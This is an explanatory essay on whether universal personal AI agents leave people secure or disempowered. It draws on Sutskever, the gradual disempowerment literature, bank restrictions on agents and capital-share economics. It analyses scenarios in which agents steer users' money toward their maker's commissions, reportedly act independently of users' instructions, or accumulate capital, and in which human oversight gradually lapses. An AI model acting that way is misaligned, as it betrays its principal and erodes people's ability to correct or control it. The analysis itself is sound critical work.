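# If everyone has an AI agent acting for them, is the arrangement stable, and do people still take part?

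## What it means for everyone to have an AI agent

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person, for example by buying things, negotiating or answering mail. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, described a future in which everybody has a very capable agent. The agent earns money for its person, argues for that person's needs in politics, and perhaps writes "a little report" on how things stand. The person answers "Great, keep it up." Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that such a person "is no longer a participant" and that one could call this a precarious place to be.

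He was answering a question about danger. Patel had asked how a world with many continent-sized AI systems could keep some kind of equilibrium when a few of them might be misaligned (pursuing aims that nobody meant them to have) and some people would want to misuse the rest. Sutskever thought things could go well for quite some time if the first such systems cared about sentient life. The long run was harder. A universal high income might keep everyone comfortable for a while, but political structures have a shelf life: a new one comes along, functions, and after some time stops functioning. Giving each person an AI that does their bidding was one candidate for an answer that lasts, and he granted that it would be good if it could go on indefinitely. The little report was his reason for doubt. (His own alternative, which he said he did not like, was for people to become part AI.)

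He did not explain why a non-participant is in a precarious position. The person may no longer be able to notice or correct an agent that goes wrong, or everyone else may lose their reasons for caring what the person wants. A separate objection is that receiving reports instead of taking part would be a poor sort of life even if it lasted forever. These three concerns need different evidence and are easy to confuse.

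### Equilibrium and stability

Economists call whoever acts for another person the agent, and the person they act for the principal. Suppose Ana, a nurse, has $60,000 in savings, split between a bank account and shares. Ana is the principal, and her AI agent moves the money to wherever it earns most, votes her shares at company meetings and sends her a one-page report every month.

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation where no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose that when everyone else has an agent, Ana earns 5% a year with one and 3% without. She keeps hers, and everyone else does the same for the same reason. They might all prefer a world without agents, where everyone earned 4% but knew what they owned, yet each would lose money by being the first to give up their agent.

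An arrangement can fail to recover from a disturbance even if nobody leaves it or would gain by leaving. Suppose Ana's agent votes her shares for a merger she would have opposed. If she reads the agent's report and objects, and the agent takes the correction, the arrangement returns to where it was. If she doesn't read it, the agent may take her silence for approval and vote the same way next time. After ten years, her votes could express preferences she never had.

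An arrangement is stable when it has both properties. Sutskever's worry seems to apply mostly to the second, since a person who only says "keep it up" isn't correcting anything.

### What Ana could keep or lose

The most obvious thing at stake for Ana is the benefit, here the return on her savings. She also has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, because the account is in her name, the votes are legally hers, and she can dismiss the agent whenever she likes. Effective control is the practical ability to understand, change or stop what the agent does in her name. Participation means taking part in the decisions herself, which is different from receiving their results.

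A person can easily have some of these without the others. Ana could collect excellent returns and hold every legal right without knowing whether her agent voted sensibly on 900 resolutions last year. She could still dismiss it, but she would have no grounds for choosing to. If she instead knew finance well, read every report and found nothing to object to for years, she would have effective control but barely participate. Someone who studies the papers and votes a dozen shares by hand participates fully but controls almost nothing.

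People already delegate some decisions. Those who put their savings in an index fund, for example, usually let the fund manager vote the shares, and few of them feel disempowered. If everyone had an AI agent, the same person would also hand over earning, buying and politics. Delegation that is harmless in one area may not stay harmless when it covers nearly all of a person's life.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, point out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible and people will have to set the guardrails in advance. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an agent's action, or can alter it, before it takes effect. If Ana has to approve every trade, either her agent trades only as fast as she can review or she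 starts approving trades without reviewing them. To keep effective control of an agent trading at machine speed, she would need to set rules beforehand and have some way of finding out whether the agent followed them.

The person in Sutskever's scenario still benefits from having an agent but has given up participating. They apparently keep formal authority, since the agent still reports to them and gets an answer. Sutskever leaves open whether they also have effective control, and much of the disagreement about his scenario depends on that question.

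### How the arrangement could fail

An agent might stop serving the person it acts for. Ana's agent could steer her savings into funds that pay its maker a commission, or pursue some aim of its own. Economists use the term agency loss for what a principal, here Ana, loses when an agent doesn't act as the principal would want. Human brokers and fund managers already cause plenty of it.

People could stop taking part even if their agents are loyal. Ana's returns might arrive every month and her agent's votes might match what she would have chosen, while she forgets how any of it works and companies and officials get used to dealing with software. Loyalty could even speed this up, because the better the agent does its job, the less reason Ana has to check on it.

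The agents could also serve some people far better than others. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two holidaymakers whose assistants want the same room on the same date. The assistants bargain, and one gives way in return for compensation that it can spend on something its user cares about more. This seems fair when the assistants are equally capable, but the same paper cites preliminary studies in which the more capable assistant got the better deal for its user. It argues that very frequent bargaining could make such an advantage matter more than it does in human markets. If Ana has the free version and the other side has a great deal of computing power, she could get the worse deal every time, even if her agent is perfectly loyal.

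### The agents on sale in late 2026

Meta released a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in Britain in November. Each Muse has its own virtual computer in the cloud, where it can open a browser, fill in forms and keep working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) mostly describes errands, such as finding a cheaper energy deal, sorting out the school calendar, chasing a refund and selling a car for more.

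According to Meta's American announcement (2026), Muse asks its user for permission before it buys anything or sends an email, and it keeps a full record of its past and planned actions that the user can see. The user can let it only read email, or both read and send it. A separate program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how Muse suggests an action and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. The user is therefore still involved, but software decides which actions the user is asked to approve.

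That is Meta's account of its own product, and the early record is mixed. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* relays a Reuters report that Meta employees had complained about Muse. One got a message from Muse containing random bank balances. Most of the problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed. Britain's data protection regulator said Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

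The other consumer product with a following is Instinct, made by a year-old startup also called Instinct. People text it through iMessage or WhatsApp, and it checks them into flights, hunts for sold-out concert tickets and arranges dinners. People can join only if a friend invites them or the company picks them from a waiting list. The company told Hindustan Times that around half of those who sign up still use it weekly after the first month, and that about 40% connect a credit card within three weeks. These are the company's own figures and its users are unusually keen, but the figures suggest that people hand over more as they get used to an agent.

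The Romanian news site HotNews describes the agents from three larger AI developers, though without user numbers:

- Google's Gemini Spark works in the background across Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs. It can pick out the messages that need an urgent reply, then rearrange a schedule or update a document.
- OpenAI's Dots, which the company announced in late September, take a project from start to finish without step-by-step instructions. The user comes back at the end, checks the result and asks for changes.
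- Anthropic's Claude Duet, from 21 October, is meant for work. It looks through a person's applications at intervals, writes a morning summary and can prepare a financial report from data that the person supplies.

According to HotNews, a person using Dots is mainly involved after the work is finished. That is fairly close to the little report, although what is at stake is a market survey rather than someone's livelihood. As these sources describe them, none of the five products earns a living for its user or lobbies for the user in politics.

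The best figures on how many people use AI agents are for Meta's Muse. Hindustan Times cites an estimate from the data firm Sensor Tower of more than 10 million downloads in a little over a month. Downloads overstate use, however. Internal data from a few weeks after the launch, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed just over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week. Use was growing quickly, though. On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that roughly a quarter of 10 million users were active on a typical day, according to the investor newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. That is about 2.5 million people. Agents are still far from universal, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester, whose remarks to Wired appear in the Swedish outlet Realtid's *Bankerna*, said that most people don't even know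 what they are.

Who pays for an agent also affects whom it serves. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. He has said the money will come from subscriptions and a cut of the transactions Muse makes possible. Meta says it does not share people's conversations with its advertising systems, but a cut of each purchase still gives it a reason to prefer an agent that buys things.

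### Why American banks restrict them

Ana's savings agent would have trouble getting started in the United States. In October 2026, several large banks and brokers moved to block or limit outside agents that log in with a customer's password. Some retailers, including Amazon, also block agents. The table draws on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* and, for PNC, on EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

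| Institution | Policy on outside agents | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logins with a customer's credentials | Reading balances through approved data-sharing services |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks attempts to move client money, 10 to 20 times a week | Building connections that can read but not transact |
| Citigroup | No logins and no transactions | Limited reading through approved services |
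| Wells Fargo | No outright block since its new terms of 24 November | Agent use at the customer's own risk |
| PNC | No transactions, from December | Whatever the bank specifically allows |

The most alarming reason for the restrictions has the weakest evidence. Madison Mills's *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley, which has also begun blocking agents, said it had observed no rogue agents on its platforms. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

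If Ana's agent logs in to her bank with her password, the bank's systems can't distinguish it from her. The agent has all her permissions, and its actions aren't recorded separately from hers. The bank therefore can't tell whether an instruction came from Ana, from a mistake by her agent, or from a thief's program posing as her agent.

The banks also have money at stake. National Law Review reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could move household cash out of checking accounts paying about 0.1% and into alternatives paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $20,000, that would raise yearly earnings from about $20 to between $660 and $1,000. One estimate is that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. An agent that served Ana well would therefore threaten her bank, whether or not it was a danger to her. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI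 Agents Move Money* notes that JPMorgan is meanwhile building its own cash-sweeping tool. The banks seem to be protecting both their customers and their cheap deposits.

Wells Fargo's new terms show how a customer can have formal authority over an AI agent without effective control of it. The bank's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, warns that it may treat requests from an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. According to Realtid, the customer is responsible even for actions that go beyond what the agent had permission to do. It adds that to end the agent's authority, the customer must withdraw it in time, keep proof of having done so and produce the proof if the bank asks. A consultant at Wolters Kluwer asked what happens if the customer does all of this and the agent carries on regardless. If that happened to Ana, she would have used her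 right to decide without effect, and the contract may still make her pay. It is unsettled how far such terms are enforceable, since American consumer law has its own rules on unauthorised electronic transfers.

Bank of America is working with AI companies on a different approach, in which a human authorises any money that leaves an account. Customers may well want this, since PYMNTS found that consumers would like an agent to ask before it completes a purchase. But Kacy Kim, a marketing professor, told Wired that people approve a goal rather than each click, and Ana's goal would be something like "keep my cash where it earns most". An agent could make hundreds of transfers to do that, and having to confirm each one would give her back much of the work she had handed over.

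## The case that people stop being participants

An argument that the person in Sutskever's scenario is in a precarious position needs five premises:

1. AI agents become better than the people they act for at earning money and at arguing for those people's interests.
2. Each person gains by delegating more, whatever everyone else does.
3. People who delegate gradually lose the skill, the information and the standing to act for themselves.
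4. Someone who can neither judge their agent nor replace it has only formal authority over it.
5. Nothing protects purely formal authority when conditions change.

If all five are true, people end up relying on an arrangement they can't defend, and this could happen even if every agent stays loyal.

The claim about formal authority follows from what effective control means, but it needs one qualification, because people can rely on other people's judgement. Ana can't audit a company's accounts, but she can pay an auditor. If there is nobody reliable she could ask, she has only formal authority.

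The other premises are empirical. One is a forecast that agents will out-earn and out-argue people. Another, that each person gains by delegating more, depends on how strong the competition is. Skill, information and standing probably decay at different speeds. Ana could find out in an afternoon which companies she owns shares in, but relearning how to read their accounts might take her a year. Standing depends on other people, so if companies stop holding meetings that a human shareholder can follow, Ana can't bring those meetings back by studying.

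The argument depends most on its last premise. Ana's right to dismiss her agent matters only while courts enforce it and her bank honours it. She rarely has to think about that today, because millions of other people want the same protection and the country's institutions need those people's work. Anyone making the argument has to explain why that would stop being true.

### Gradual disempowerment

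The fullest explanation comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that six researchers released in January 2025. A version titled *Position* later appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. By gradual disempowerment they mean that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without any sudden takeover. They make six claims:

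1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, people will have less influence of either sort, and the results may drift away from what they want.
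4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system can make the others worse. Money, for example, buys political influence, which can bring in more money.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end may be unable to feed themselves.

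Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system, whether software or a whole economy, gives people what they want. They call it explicit when people get what they want through votes, purchases, boycotts and strikes, and implicit when they get it because the system can't run without them.

Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas all want to earn a living, and none of them has to care about the customer. Customers have money to spend mainly because they also do useful work. Labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so people account for most of both supply and demand.

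Something similar holds for states and cultures. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. An ideology that AI systems could keep spreading by themselves would face no such limit.

Ana votes every few years and sometimes switches brands, which gives her a little explicit influence. But the hospital where she works as a nurse also needs her, so other people have a reason to care whether she is healthy, trained and able to get to work. If machines did her job, she could still vote and switch brands, but other people would no longer have that reason to care.

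The evidence for implicit alignment has to be indirect, because nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need people. The paper says this is also why the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognise. The paper relies instead on partial comparisons, such as governments that live off oil revenue rather than taxes.

### Comfortable people with little influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people may live well but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, where the systems stop providing for them or turn against them.

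| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay wealthy through investments or state payments, while AI makes more of the decisions | People struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes but becomes marginal, and AI selects most of what people see | People can't understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
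| State | Services improve and elections continue, but citizens have little effect on decisions | People live under laws they can't follow, and the state treats them as a nuisance |

Sutskever's scenario looks like a prosperous version of relative disempowerment. It is precarious because it could become absolute disempowerment, for example if AI-run businesses outbid people for scarce resources.

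Suppose Ana's income grows by 5% a year for 20 years while the economy, most of it run by AI, grows by 30% a year. She ends up with about 2.7 times her original income in an economy about 190 times its original size. She can buy more of most things, but if land prices have risen in line with the economy, she can afford only about a seventieth as much land. She would have become richer but lost her chance of owning a home. The growth rates are invented, and the problem wouldn't arise if her income kept pace with the economy. But the example shows why prosperity could hide a loss of economic influence for many years.

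### Why loyal agents might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, because societies can drift away from what people want even when each system does what someone asked.

Suppose Ana, a nurse, tells her agent to put her savings into the companies with the highest returns, and those companies have replaced their staff with AI. Millions of other agents do the same. Hospitals that still employ nurses then find it harder to raise money, and Ana loses her job. Her agent made no mistake, because given what everyone else's agents were doing, she would have been even worse off if it had invested differently.

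In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz imagines an extreme case of this, in which everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its user, and companies and governments have more powerful ones. Anyone who insists on making their own decisions then loses to those who let the AI decide. He thinks the six claims need a seventh, that people will increasingly let AI systems act without direct control because this works better. This seventh claim is about competition and needs separate evidence.

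People's participation could start to decline before agents act alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), two of whose authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, predicts that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could win by producing work more cheaply, even if it reflects human values less well.

All this seems right about agents that just follow instructions, but it is less clear for agents that do what their principals would want if they understood the situation. Such an agent might warn Ana about what everyone's investments were doing to hospitals, then negotiate with other agents to avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates that advocate faithfully for people among their possible remedies. Whether loyalty is enough may depend on whether loyal agents can make and keep agreements with each other.

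### How pressure spreads between systems

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep each other in check, because each can influence the others, including in ways that go against the public's interests. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing people with AI could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, and use the extra profits that result to pay for more.

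Trying to repair one system can also strain another further. Take the universal high income that Sutskever mentioned. If the state taxes AI companies and sends Ana a monthly payment, she no longer needs a job, but the economic problem has become a political one because she now depends on the state and it no longer depends on her taxes. If the state also regulates AI-made media to protect her from manipulation, it gains power over what she hears about the state.

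Even without these links, companies, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to hand work to AI, so all three systems could come to rely less on people at the same time.

However, the links that let harm spread between systems can also help people. For example, public anger can lead to regulation that restrains companies. The paper shows that the systems won't automatically protect people, but not that harm in one will spread to the others.

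### From slow deliberation to empty votes

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen inside a government after the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Policy myopia is the habit of responding to visible crises while neglecting slower, less visible risks.

In Sahoo's account, AI systems that steer public money and attention favour whatever is most striking at the moment. Officials have to respond quickly, so human deliberation starts to look too slow and they skip it. Experts in long-term problems leave or move to emergency work. The institution gets worse at deliberating, so skipping deliberation makes more sense the next time. Eventually nobody has the knowledge or the standing to challenge what the AI recommends. People still vote, and their representatives still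 approve budgets, but the real decisions have already been made elsewhere.

Sahoo also gives a mathematical model. If C is people's capacity to contest AI decisions, then each year

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

where D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 if people left their capacity unused that year and 0 if they didn't. With complete delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17% a year, leaving about 16% of it after ten years.

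Sahoo concludes that a point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years, and that ordinary safeguards, such as formal channels for challenging AI decisions, only delay it. But the equation practically guarantees this result, because both of its terms subtract from capacity. Capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, however much anyone spends on training, and any steady amount of delegation eventually brings it to zero. Sahoo reports that a full package of reforms would let capacity recover, but the published equation has no term that could raise it.

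The data behind the model are also weak. One source for the rate at which unused skills fade is "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", whose title suggests the opposite. Sahoo also tests the model against history and finds that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. AI wasn't allocating the budget in those years, so at most this shows that governments neglect prevention even without AI. Sahoo also equates the 2007 figure with about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent trillions that year.

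The chain of events is still a reasonable hypothesis. Sahoo suggests checking it by tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long experts stay in prevention jobs, and we would learn more from those figures than from the model.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely because societies push back. Jedlička complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes things worse and contains little about people who see what is happening, organise and change its course.

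Much of the case is historical. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. People who feel they are losing a freedom also become motivated to win it back, a psychological mechanism called reactance. A single worldwide outcome seems less likely because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and China has tighter control over how companies use AI.

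People could resist even before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls a break in social life that people cause by expecting a dramatic advance in AI a "social singularity". If enough people expect to be disempowered, they might force governments to restrict AI and so prevent the disempowerment they predicted.

I think this is a good objection to the idea that the story would unfold smoothly, but a weaker one to its ending. Jedlička concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and people would lose that leverage, so resistance would probably have to come early. Resistance also needs a grievance, and Jedlička's rebels are mostly people who have lost jobs or autonomy. Someone with a high income and a loyal agent has much less to rebel against, so the objection is weakest for the comfortable version that Sutskever described.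 Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance must succeed, and accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment.

A simpler objection is that people would notice they were losing control and take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating a lot doesn't by itself mean permanent disempowerment. People may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the systems they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control has to explain how all of these would disappear.

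The loss of participation might be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control could go undetected until people have already given up their authority. This hasn't been shown, because nobody has a good measure of disempowerment yet. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends unsupervised, but they don't know at what level people would lose the ability to recover.

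Even noticing might not be enough, since whoever gives up their agent first still loses money. Mowshowitz argues that if countries can't agree to pause AI development, they will find it even harder to agree not to use AI, because every person and company would have something to gain by cheating. But institutions sometimes act early. American banks restricted outside agents while the agents were still new, though partly out of self-interest.

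The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asks when humans were ever in control. He says a single person has always had almost no bargaining power against an organised society, yet society rarely takes advantage of it. He expects competing AI systems to check each other indefinitely. Mowshowitz answers that nobody had to be in charge as long as the economy and the state needed people, and that checks and balances among humans do nothing to protect monkeys. But the monkey comparison only works if the agents have stopped representing people, because Ana's agent is supposed to act for her, and nobody in a human negotiation acts for the monkeys.

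### Is it bad in itself not to take part?

Suppose someone could guarantee that Ana's agent will stay loyal forever, that her money will keep arriving, and that her votes will always match what she would have chosen. It isn't obvious that she has lost anything.

Kulveit and colleagues say that a culture in which people rely on AI to select and create most things is not obviously bad in itself, and object mainly that people would be less able to steer it. But they call relative disempowerment in the economy an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards don't fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. That is an objection to losing control, and people might keep control without taking part. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

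The same paper summarises three forms of disempowerment that Bales described in 2024. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. With the guarantee, Ana would escape the first two, but she might still be disenfranchised.

It is hard to see what Ana would lose by having software handle ordinary errands, such as chasing a refund. *Who's in Charge?* says that deferring to an AI is not inherently a problem, but that it matters whether it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own.

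Politics is a harder case. If a town's foreign governor always did exactly what the residents would have voted for, many of them would still want elections. Some would worry that the next governor might be worse, while others would want to govern themselves regardless. A guarantee that future governors would be just as faithful would satisfy only the first group, and no evidence about stability could settle the disagreement between the two.

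The guarantee also assumes that there is a fact about what Ana would have chosen, and there may not be one if she never thinks about mergers or elections. People often work out what they want by arguing, choosing and living with the results. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, so if AI produced most of the culture, Ana's agent could faithfully serve wishes that other AI systems had given her. Sahoo worries about the opposite case, where AI systems keep serving the values people had at setup, even after those people have changed their minds.

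If this is right, an agent can't work out what would serve its principal unless the principal takes some part. Ana wouldn't have to vote on 900 resolutions a year, but she would have to be involved enough to keep forming her own opinions. Nobody knows how much involvement that takes.

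## The case that people stay secure as owners

A retired teacher owns small pieces of thousands of companies through her pension fund. She takes no part in running them and couldn't explain how most make money, but her payments arrive every month and few people would call her position precarious. If AI did all the work, people who owned capital could perhaps live the same way. Capital here means the things besides labour that produce goods and services, such as factories, data centres and robots, and the shares that give people a claim on them.

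The argument is that somebody has to own the robots and the companies that run them. AIs that work without pay have no income, so everything the economy earns goes to the owners, who are people. Suppose an AI replaces Ana at the hospital. The money that paid her wages now goes to whoever owns the hospital and the AI, or to patients as lower prices. If Ana owns enough shares, the income from them can replace her wages. She doesn't have to understand the business, since a loyal agent will do that for her.

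Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He calls his notes very rough, but he identifies a weak point in their argument. If wages disappear, humanity's share of income falls only if something other than a human gets the money, and he found little in their paper on why AIs would come to own capital.

Davidson also argues that even if AIs did earn wages, they would have almost nothing left to save. If an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run and firms will pay $5, people will keep adding copies until the pay falls close to $1. If wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. A commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, because competition would drive down their profits. The commenter argued that some AIs would earn more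 than they cost and reinvest the difference. Davidson conceded that wages wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of running an AI, but he thought they might come close.

Davidson argues that competition gives people a reason to hand over decisions but no obvious reason to hand over ownership. He could let his AIs make as much money as possible, never check on them, and still own what they earned. He expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making, and he thinks that could be a very good outcome if the AIs are competent and well-intentioned.

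### Why owners would earn almost everything

Owners have always had to share with workers. The capital share, meaning the part of national income that goes to owners instead of workers, has historically stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why it has stayed there and why AI could push it towards 100%. (Philip Trammell is an economist, and Patel is the interviewer to whom Sutskever described his scenario.)

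Suppose owners have 100 machines that each earn $10 a year, or $1,000 in total, and then build 100 more. If there aren't enough workers to operate the new machines, earnings per machine might fall to $4. The owners would then make only $800, while wages would rise because employers were competing for workers. Robots that need no workers aren't limited by this shortage. If each robot still earns $9 after the number doubles, the owners make $1,800. They can keep building, and their income outgrows wages until wages are a negligible share of total income.

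The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has mostly been a complement to labour, meaning that machines needed workers. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence for this in the United States. When the rich saved more, they lowered the return on their own savings and raised other people's wages. Under full automation, machines could replace workers, so this effect would disappear and wealth would keep concentrating as Piketty argued.

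All this depends on AI and robots replacing people nearly everywhere. If people remained essential for some important goods and services, labour's share of income might even rise.

### Which people would be secure

If Ana's $60,000 in savings earned 5% a year, she would have $3,000 a year to live on. At 30% she would have $18,000, and at 100%, which is conceivable in an economy where robots build robots, she would have $60,000. Her security depends on how fast the automated economy grows and on what happens to prices. A colleague with no savings would have no investment income at any of these rates.

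Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households own, and the bottom half hold 1%. Poorer people's wealth is often a house, and a cheap house would probably gain little value from automation because it doesn't help build or run robots.

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could bring the coefficient to about 0.95, even if everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and rate of return.

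In practice the rich save more and earn better returns, partly because they can invest in companies that don't sell shares to the public. Such companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If two equal fortunes grow at 10% and 8% a year, the first will be more than six times as large as the second after a century. In the past, wars, spendthrift heirs and successful newcomers broke up old fortunes before the compounding went too far. Permanent property rights would protect Ana's savings, but they would also let large fortunes compound without interruption. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with people who start very rich, save patiently and take enough risk to keep growing without going bust.

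They think that only a steeply progressive tax on capital, or something close to it, could prevent this, and that countries would have to impose it together. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all new investment in the other. She would then have twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax after nearly a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return.

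Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own significant capital, and he expects power to concentrate among them. But he doubts that all humans would lose power while their AIs do what they want. He guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His argument therefore supports the security of large owners much better than the security of everyone with an agent.

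### If the distribution of wealth froze

The blogger L Rudolf L worries less about poverty than about a society where nobody's position can change. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, he argues that people without money rise mainly by being unusually good at something, and that AI would take this route away. An investor looking for a brilliant founder could run an AI instead of backing a person. If everyone also had equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes would grow at about the same rate and the ranking of who is richest would stop changing. His best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where children's place in society would depend on what their parents had owned before AI arrived.

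The blogger Scott Alexander doubts this prediction in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Voters who tolerate billionaires today because capitalism needs them might not tolerate immortal ones who do no work. He thinks it pretty likely that governments would tax such fortunes down. Heirs could also divide them, although he expects some families to keep theirs whole.

He also points out that small differences in when people invest could matter more than how wealthy they are today. Suppose everyone gets a basic income of $50,000 and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of that income has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all has only the next payment. People alive now would have centuries to invest before most of their descendants were born. The greatest inequality might then be between generations, with a nurse like Ana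 in the richer one.

Alexander is even less worried in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), where he calls capture by oligarchs "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance. He says people would be fine even then, because some of the future rich have already pledged to give money away. His worst case is owning a moon in somebody else's galaxy. This is partly a joke, but his reassurance depends on the generosity of the rich. People who live on gifts can be comfortable for a very long time, but they don't have an owner's security.

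### The aristocrats' experience

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Dos Capital*, lists several unstated assumptions behind Trammell and Patel's forecast, including that people remain the owners of capital. If AIs are allowed to own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it. Kulveit made a similar objection in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, putting the likely human share of capital at roughly zero. He argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that AIs would know more about them than human investors do.

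Europe's landowning aristocrats are the main historical precedent. When the Industrial Revolution began, they owned most of the capital and controlled most governments, and industry badly needed investment. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were minor players in most industrial countries, including several where no revolution had overthrown them, which suggests that owning the old capital was not enough to own the new.

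Some landlords lost ground because they owned the wrong things. They knew what a field would yield but couldn't tell a good cotton mill from a bad one. The mills earned more than the land and could expand much faster. Spreading money across the whole economy would have helped, but that is difficult when most of the growth is in firms that don't exist yet. Industrialists often started with a small loan and financed each new factory from the profits of the last, so outsiders had few chances to buy in. Index funds today also miss this early growth, because they hold companies that are already large.

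Landlords also could no longer collect most of the income their land made possible. Suppose a plot yields $100 of grain whoever farms it. The landlord knows this and can charge a rent that leaves the farmer with little more than a living. If an industrialist builds a mill there instead, he might make $1,000 before rent. The landlord doesn't know how much the mill makes, and other landlords nearby would also like the tenant, so the rent might be only $150. The industrialist keeps the other $850 and can soon buy his own land. An AI business that rents a human-owned data centre could accumulate wealth in the same way, if the law or a loophole let it keep its profits.

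Absentee owners also struggle to control their managers. A shareholder in 500 companies has little reason to study any one of them, while its managers think about it all day and control what she learns. Shareholders can sometimes stop the worst abuses, but they rarely decide what a company does. They would have even less influence over a company in a month-old industry whose AI managers worked faster than shareholders could follow.

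Many aristocrats were still well off after their class declined. Plenty of their descendants are still rich, and even a family left with one country house has medicine and travel that no eighteenth-century duke could buy. However, people mostly remember the families that survived. Europe had perhaps three to four million nobles in the eighteenth century, and revolutions, wars and land reforms ruined many of them. A fair test would count what became of all of them, but people on both sides have argued from examples instead.

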